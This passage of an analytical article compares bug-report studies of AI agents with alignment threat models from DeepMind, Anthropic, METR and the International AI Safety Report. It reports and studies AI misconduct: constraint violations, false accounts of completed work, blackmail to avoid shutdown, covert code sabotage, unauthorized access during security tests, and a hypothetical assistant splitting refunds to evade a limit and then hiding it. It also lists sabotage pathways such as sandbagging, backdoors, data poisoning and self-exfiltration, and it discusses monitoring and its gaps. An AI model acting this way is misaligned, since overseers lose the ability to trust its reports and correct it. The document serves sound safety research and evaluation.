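*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used the same 14 modes and found a different ranking. It tested agents that can consult a stronger model, and reports that the dominant errors were incorrect checking and ignoring another agent's input, which makes up only 1.9% of the labels in the original study. Ignoring input was common on programming tasks when something outside the agent decided when the agent should get advice, and much rarer on a different benchmark. Several of the modes can't occur unless agents communicate, so their share depends on how the experimenters set up the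 system.

A failure mode also doesn't always cause a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) looked for the 14 modes in both failed and successful runs of agents on diagnostic tasks.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect checking | Successful runs with incorrect checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect checking is associated with failure, appearing in 94% of failed runs with GPT-OSS-120B, but it also appeared in half of the successful ones. A study that examined only failed runs could easily overestimate how much damage incorrect checking does.

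People who read complete records of a failure still disagree about what caused it. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and the step that caused each failure in a set of multi-agent runs. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators. Bug reports usually contain far less information than these records, so causes inferred from them should be at least as uncertain.

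Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, and it keeps each annotator's choice and reasoning. Three engineers could blame the shop assistant's missing order number on the model, the tool's description or the lack of a check, and the failure would then count toward all three classes. The shares would add up to more than 100%, but readers could see how much depended on judgment.

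### Conclusions that hold under every definition

The defects that maintainers accept and repair are mostly outside the model. In the framework study by Zhang and colleagues, the model would account for only 22% of faults even if it were blamed for every agent-specific one, including those in prompts that the frameworks' own developers wrote. In the coding-tool study by Zhang, Dai and colleagues, the model would account for less than half of the total even if every report they removed were counted as a separate model failure. These results describe accepted bug reports, so readers can use them with some confidence to decide where to assign engineers, but not to learn what most often goes wrong for users.

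Model failures are also common as a share of attempts. There were 203 failures in 900 attempts, or 23%, and that rate does not depend on how common integration bugs are elsewhere. Newer models would probably fail less often on the same tasks, and the rate for other kinds of work could be higher or lower.

The ranking of the most common failure classes is much less certain. It can change depending on whether a study counts API misuse as a programming error or an integration failure, and on how many small coding errors developers fix without reporting them.

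## What alignment threat models put first and how the record compares

Maintainers sort bug reports about failures that have already happened, while alignment researchers start with threat models of harms they want to prevent. Some of the most influential threat models are now public.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

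| Area | What happens | Main driver | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | The world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | People, organizations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | No |

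DeepMind's researchers leave out mistakes because they involve no adversary. They expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though the researchers concede that this is partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. Each structural risk tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone.

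None of this implies that misuse and misalignment are common. The plan describes an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for a severe risk before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind it. To limit speculation, DeepMind's Shah and colleagues prioritize risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise and postpone others, such as new dangers from superintelligence.

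Most of the failures in bug reports would count as mistakes in this scheme, and none would count as severe. Losing years of photographs is terrible for the person who took them, but it doesn't significantly harm humanity.

Whether a failure is a mistake or misalignment depends on what the system knew. DeepMind uses "knowingly" very broadly. The term covers an instinctive bias from training or an honest belief that a harmful action is good, and it doesn't require the system to hide anything. So some of the ignored instructions that Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions might be small cases of misalignment, while others were mistakes.

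### Malfunctions in the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The nations at the Bletchley AI summit commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of the advisory panel.

IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the review's three categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and a possible loss of control. An AI system that invents a returns policy and one that escapes human control therefore belong to the same category, though DeepMind's plan would separate them.

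Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as examples of unreliability, all of which are familiar from the bug studies. No combination of current methods eliminates such failures, and agents make them more dangerous because people have less chance to step in. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports the experts' conclusion that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

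Common failures are more prominent here than in DeepMind's plan, partly because the international experts survey evidence about many kinds of harm, while DeepMind is choosing technical research that could prevent the most extreme ones.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment threat model concerns an AI system with powerful access inside an organization. The system might use this access to tamper with the organization's work or decisions in a way that makes later disasters more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen:

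- Doing deliberately poor work on safety research in general, known as sandbagging
- Undermining particular safety projects
- Planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
- Poisoning the training data of future models
- Copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- Running inside the company without authorization
- Undermining research at other AI developers
- Undermining decisions in major governments

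Anthropic rated the overall risk as low in its August 2026 risk report. The previous edition rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

The rating depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without the company noticing. The absence of serious sabotage in Anthropic's logs is good evidence that its models aren't attempting any if that claim is true, but much weaker evidence if it is false.

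As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and Anthropic's checks would detect 90% of such models with no false alarms. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 1% (0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9)). If the checks would detect only 20% of misaligned models, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8%. A public issue tracker would expose hardly any, so a lack of sabotage reports there would leave the chance close to 10%.

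Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

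The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, it may not stay low for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

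### Where each priority appears in the record

| Priority | In the record | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and unreliable answers | Often seen | Failed repairs, wrong diagnoses, invented facts |
| Breaking limits that people set | Often seen, rarely with lasting damage | Constraint violations in 38% of coding episodes |
| False accounts of an agent's own work | Often seen, but intent is seldom clear | Inaccurate self-reporting in 23% of coding episodes |
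| Breaking into outside systems | Seen rarely, mostly during security evaluations | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Misuse | Seldom visible | 221 vulnerabilities, which show openings for attack but not how often people used them |
| Covert sabotage of code or research data | Seen almost only in tests | Simulations with high stakes |
| Sandbagging on safety research | Not detectable in bug reports | None |
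| Backdoors or poisoned data for future models | Not detectable in bug reports | None |
| Unauthorized copies of a model | Not detectable in bug reports | None |
| Structural and systemic risks | Not detectable in bug reports | None |

The evidence of sabotage comes mostly from experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs and reported that agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier experiments, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These cases show that models will do such things under some conditions, but the experimenters created those conditions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary work. A possible exception outside simulations is the OpenAI grading model that tried to upload fraudulent evaluation reports.

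Even if a model did plant a backdoor, a bug study would probably misclassify it. If an agent deliberately left out a permission check, the omission would look just like one made by a forgetful human programmer, and a security researcher would file it under conventional flaws. Sandbagging is even harder to find, because nobody reports a bug when an agent fails to think of a good experiment.

To assess such threats, evaluators need access to the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It examines the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission or control.

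How rare a failure seems also depends on how often agents have the opportunity to commit it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is less than one case per 100 million transcripts, but the scan deliberately covered many kinds of runs, and only 9.2 million transcripts had features, such as web addresses, that warranted a closer look.

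The rate was far higher when a model had both an opportunity and a reason to go too far. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%). The behavior can therefore be much more common than it was in the 481 million transcripts, although this rate should not be applied to ordinary use.

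Anthropic also had trouble finding its four cases. Its initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs that had internet access, and staff found the fourth case only later, while collecting material for METR. A volunteer who maintains an open-source agent has far less information to work with.

### The case for following the record

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people debating AI policy tend to assume the technology works, and so neglect those harmed when it doesn't. Their classification of failures includes impossible tasks, bad engineering, breakdowns after release and exaggerated claims about what a product can do. On this view, an expired login or a false report that a task is done deserves attention because, unlike an imagined catastrophe, it has already wasted someone's time or money.

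In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that badly misunderstands its instructions should fail at that earlier stage. They favor making society more resilient, which would help whether or not the worst predictions come true.

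The bug studies support part of this. Developers can reproduce many common failures, fix them and test the fixes, but nobody can yet do the same for an attempt to take over a government.

But counts of past failures are a poor guide to rare ones. If agents caused a catastrophe once in every million sessions, a study of 20,574 sessions would have a 98% chance of finding none. Yet at that rate, the 13 million Copilot sessions in Microsoft's June 2026 sample would have included about 13 catastrophes. Failures that the agent conceals are even harder to count, since collecting more reports won't reveal them.

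AI agents' failures may also be correlated. Thousands of agents can run on the same model, so a tendency that causes no harm for months may affect many of them at once when circumstances change. An incident database would count the attack on Hugging Face as one event, although about 700 agents joined it.

Gradual adoption only partly protects against this. Good behavior in minor tasks shows little about a model that behaves differently when the stakes are higher. People also don't always decide how much access an agent gets. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet.

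Critics of threat models can reply that if researchers may assign any severity to a disaster that has never happened, they can always rank it above the failures that have. DeepMind's rule of focusing on foreseeable capabilities helps, although people disagree about what is foreseeable.

Better measurement would help more, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

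### Eleven episodes against 14,600

Session logs allow a rough comparison of frequency and severity. Of the 16,118 breakdowns that Tang and colleagues collected, about 14,587 cost the developer only effort or trust, and 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. The 11 would match the total cost of the minor ones if each were, on average, this many times as costly:

14,587 / 11 ≈ 1,326

Suppose each minor episode takes up 12.7 minutes, the average time developers in the study by Yang and colleagues needed to correct a false claim. All the minor episodes together would then take up about 3,100 hours. To match that, each of the 11 would have to take up about 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

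Some of the rarer incidents probably took much less than seven weeks to fix. A developer can usually restore downgraded software packages in a day or so. Recovering from destroyed user accounts could take longer than seven weeks, especially if the developer's customers also lost data. The common failures may well have taken more time in total in this sample, but a single incident with a very long recovery could reverse that result.

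This calculation leaves out 1,361 episodes of reversible damage. If each of those were ten times as harmful as a minor episode, each of the 11 would have to be about 2,600 times as harmful as a minor one for their total harm to match that of all the other episodes.

A count of 11 is also uncertain, even if every label is correct. If such episodes occur independently, the 95% Poisson interval for the long-run average in samples of this size is about 5.5 to 19.7. Mislabeling could make a bigger difference than this sampling error.

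| Assumption | Lasting-damage episodes | Times as costly each must be |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 5.5 | 2,660 |
| The published count | 11 | 1,330 |
| High end of the interval | 19.7 | 740 |
| One in 200 "minor" episodes really did lasting damage | 84 | 170 |
| Lasting damage in 2% of all episodes | 322 | 45 |

The last row uses the upper limit from the repeat analysis with Claude Opus 4.8, which found only 362 episodes. At the published rate of 0.07%, that many episodes would include about 0.25 cases on average, so the repeat analysis couldn't confirm a rate that low.

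The human check of 100 of GPT-5.4's labels doesn't settle this either, because it had only about a 7% chance of including any of the 11. Nobody has properly tested how well GPT-5.4 recognizes lasting damage.

The comparison is useful for deciding how to spend money on today's coding tools. It can't rank catastrophic misalignment, because the sample contains no catastrophes.

It also assumes that developers will keep watching their agents. Tang and colleagues warn that the low rate of damage isn't evidence that agents are safe, since developers often stepped in before a mistake could spread. They say this protection is unlikely to scale as agents do longer tasks in the background. When agents did damage in command-line sessions, 7.8% of cases affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.6% in editors. The published percentages imply that six of the 11 worst episodes came from the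 command line and five from editors. As a share of all episodes in each setting, the worst ones were about twice as common on the command line, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Where the two concerns meet

Engineers and alignment researchers often need to fix the same things. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the unauthorized access by its models, including the incident in the UK tests, to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, an annotator limited to one root cause could reasonably have chosen configuration, the second-largest class of bugs in the coding tools.

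The chance of harm from misbehavior can be written as a product:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access, given an attempt) × P(nobody stops it, given access)

Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in one session in 1,000, its sandbox fails to stop 1% of those attempts, and monitoring misses half of the ones that get through. Harm would occur once in 200,000 sessions. If a configuration mistake raised the sandbox's failure rate to 10%, harm would occur once in 20,000 sessions, even though the model hadn't changed.

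This makes ordinary permission bugs more important than their 4.1% share of reports about coding tools suggests. But the calculation assumes the sandbox fails at a fixed rate, and a persistent agent may search for a weak spot. DeepMind therefore plans to treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit its access in case it is misaligned.

The companies' own safeguards have ordinary bugs too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a gap in the company's chemical and biological classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, that went unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists lapses including a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Neither lapse requires a misaligned model, but such a model could exploit the unmonitored access.

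False reports also matter to both groups. An agent that overstates its results can waste a developer's afternoon. At a company that uses agents for safety research, the same habit could make a weak safeguard look strong. DeepMind expects AI may have to take on more of this research if progress accelerates. If an agent tests a monitor on only half of the attacks but reports that the monitor caught them all, the monitor is equally unreliable whether the agent was careless or sabotaging the work.

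An agent that ignores a limit by editing a file against instructions usually causes a nuisance, but one with access to a cloud account can cause a disaster without any bad motive. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. That seems sensible, and it weakens the case for leaving mistakes out of a threat model as AI developers and governments give agents more important work. DeepMind's plan does recommend protections against mistakes, such as checking an agent's actions before they take effect and releasing systems in stages.

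Honest mistakes and misalignment call for different approaches to training. When an agent keeps making an honest mistake, a developer can collect examples and train the next model to avoid it. DeepMind's researchers warn that training on a monitor's alarms in this way could teach a misaligned system to hide its bad behavior rather than stop it. Fewer complaints would then look like an improvement, even though the behavior had become harder to detect.

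### What would count as an early sign of misalignment

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) classifies incidents by overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. The word "knowingly" makes this definition stricter than that of Tang and colleagues, who also counted simple misunderstandings.

Suppose the online shop lets its assistant refund up to $50 without a manager's approval, and the shop owes a customer $80. If the assistant refunds the full $80, the limit may have dropped out of its context. If it makes two refunds of $40, it may be evading the rule, or it may have taken the limit to apply to each payment. It would be much more worrying if the assistant noted that the manager would object, entered the second refund under another customer's order and told the manager it had made only one.

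| Weak evidence | Stronger evidence of the same kind |
|---|---|
| An agent ignores a limit once | It keeps breaking a limit that it has just acknowledged |
| It claims that tests passed when they failed | It changes the test records before making the claim |
| It deletes the wrong folder | It deletes logs that would show what it did |
| It confesses to a bad motive when a user asks for one | It behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching |
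| Complaints about disobedience increase | Disobedience increases on a fixed set of tasks |

Crashes, retry loops and badly formatted tool calls are very weak evidence of misalignment. The growing share of constraint violations among developers' corrections is also very weak evidence, because corrections have become less frequent overall, so the share could grow without violations becoming more common.

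Even with the stronger evidence, an investigator should confirm that the harness delivered the instruction, then repeat the task with a different harness. If the behavior disappears, the problem may lie in the prompt or the code, whereas the model is a likelier cause if it continues, although that still doesn't establish a motive.

A more direct test is to run the same tasks with and without a statement that nobody will review the logs. Suppose an agent breaks a limit in 2% of the runs it believes are monitored and 6% of the others. Researchers would need about 370 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A few alarming screenshots can help researchers decide what to test, but they don't replace such a test.

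The result would still be hard to interpret if the model suspected a test in both groups, because it might then follow the rule in both. The international experts found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may be more common than it believes.

Clear signs also might not appear in time. DeepMind's plan relies on AI capabilities growing without large jumps, which would let developers discover flaws in their methods along the way. If that's right, small cases of concealment should show up in logs before models are capable of very harmful ones. But Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In that case, developers could get very little warning of very harmful concealment, even after years of ordinary bug reports.
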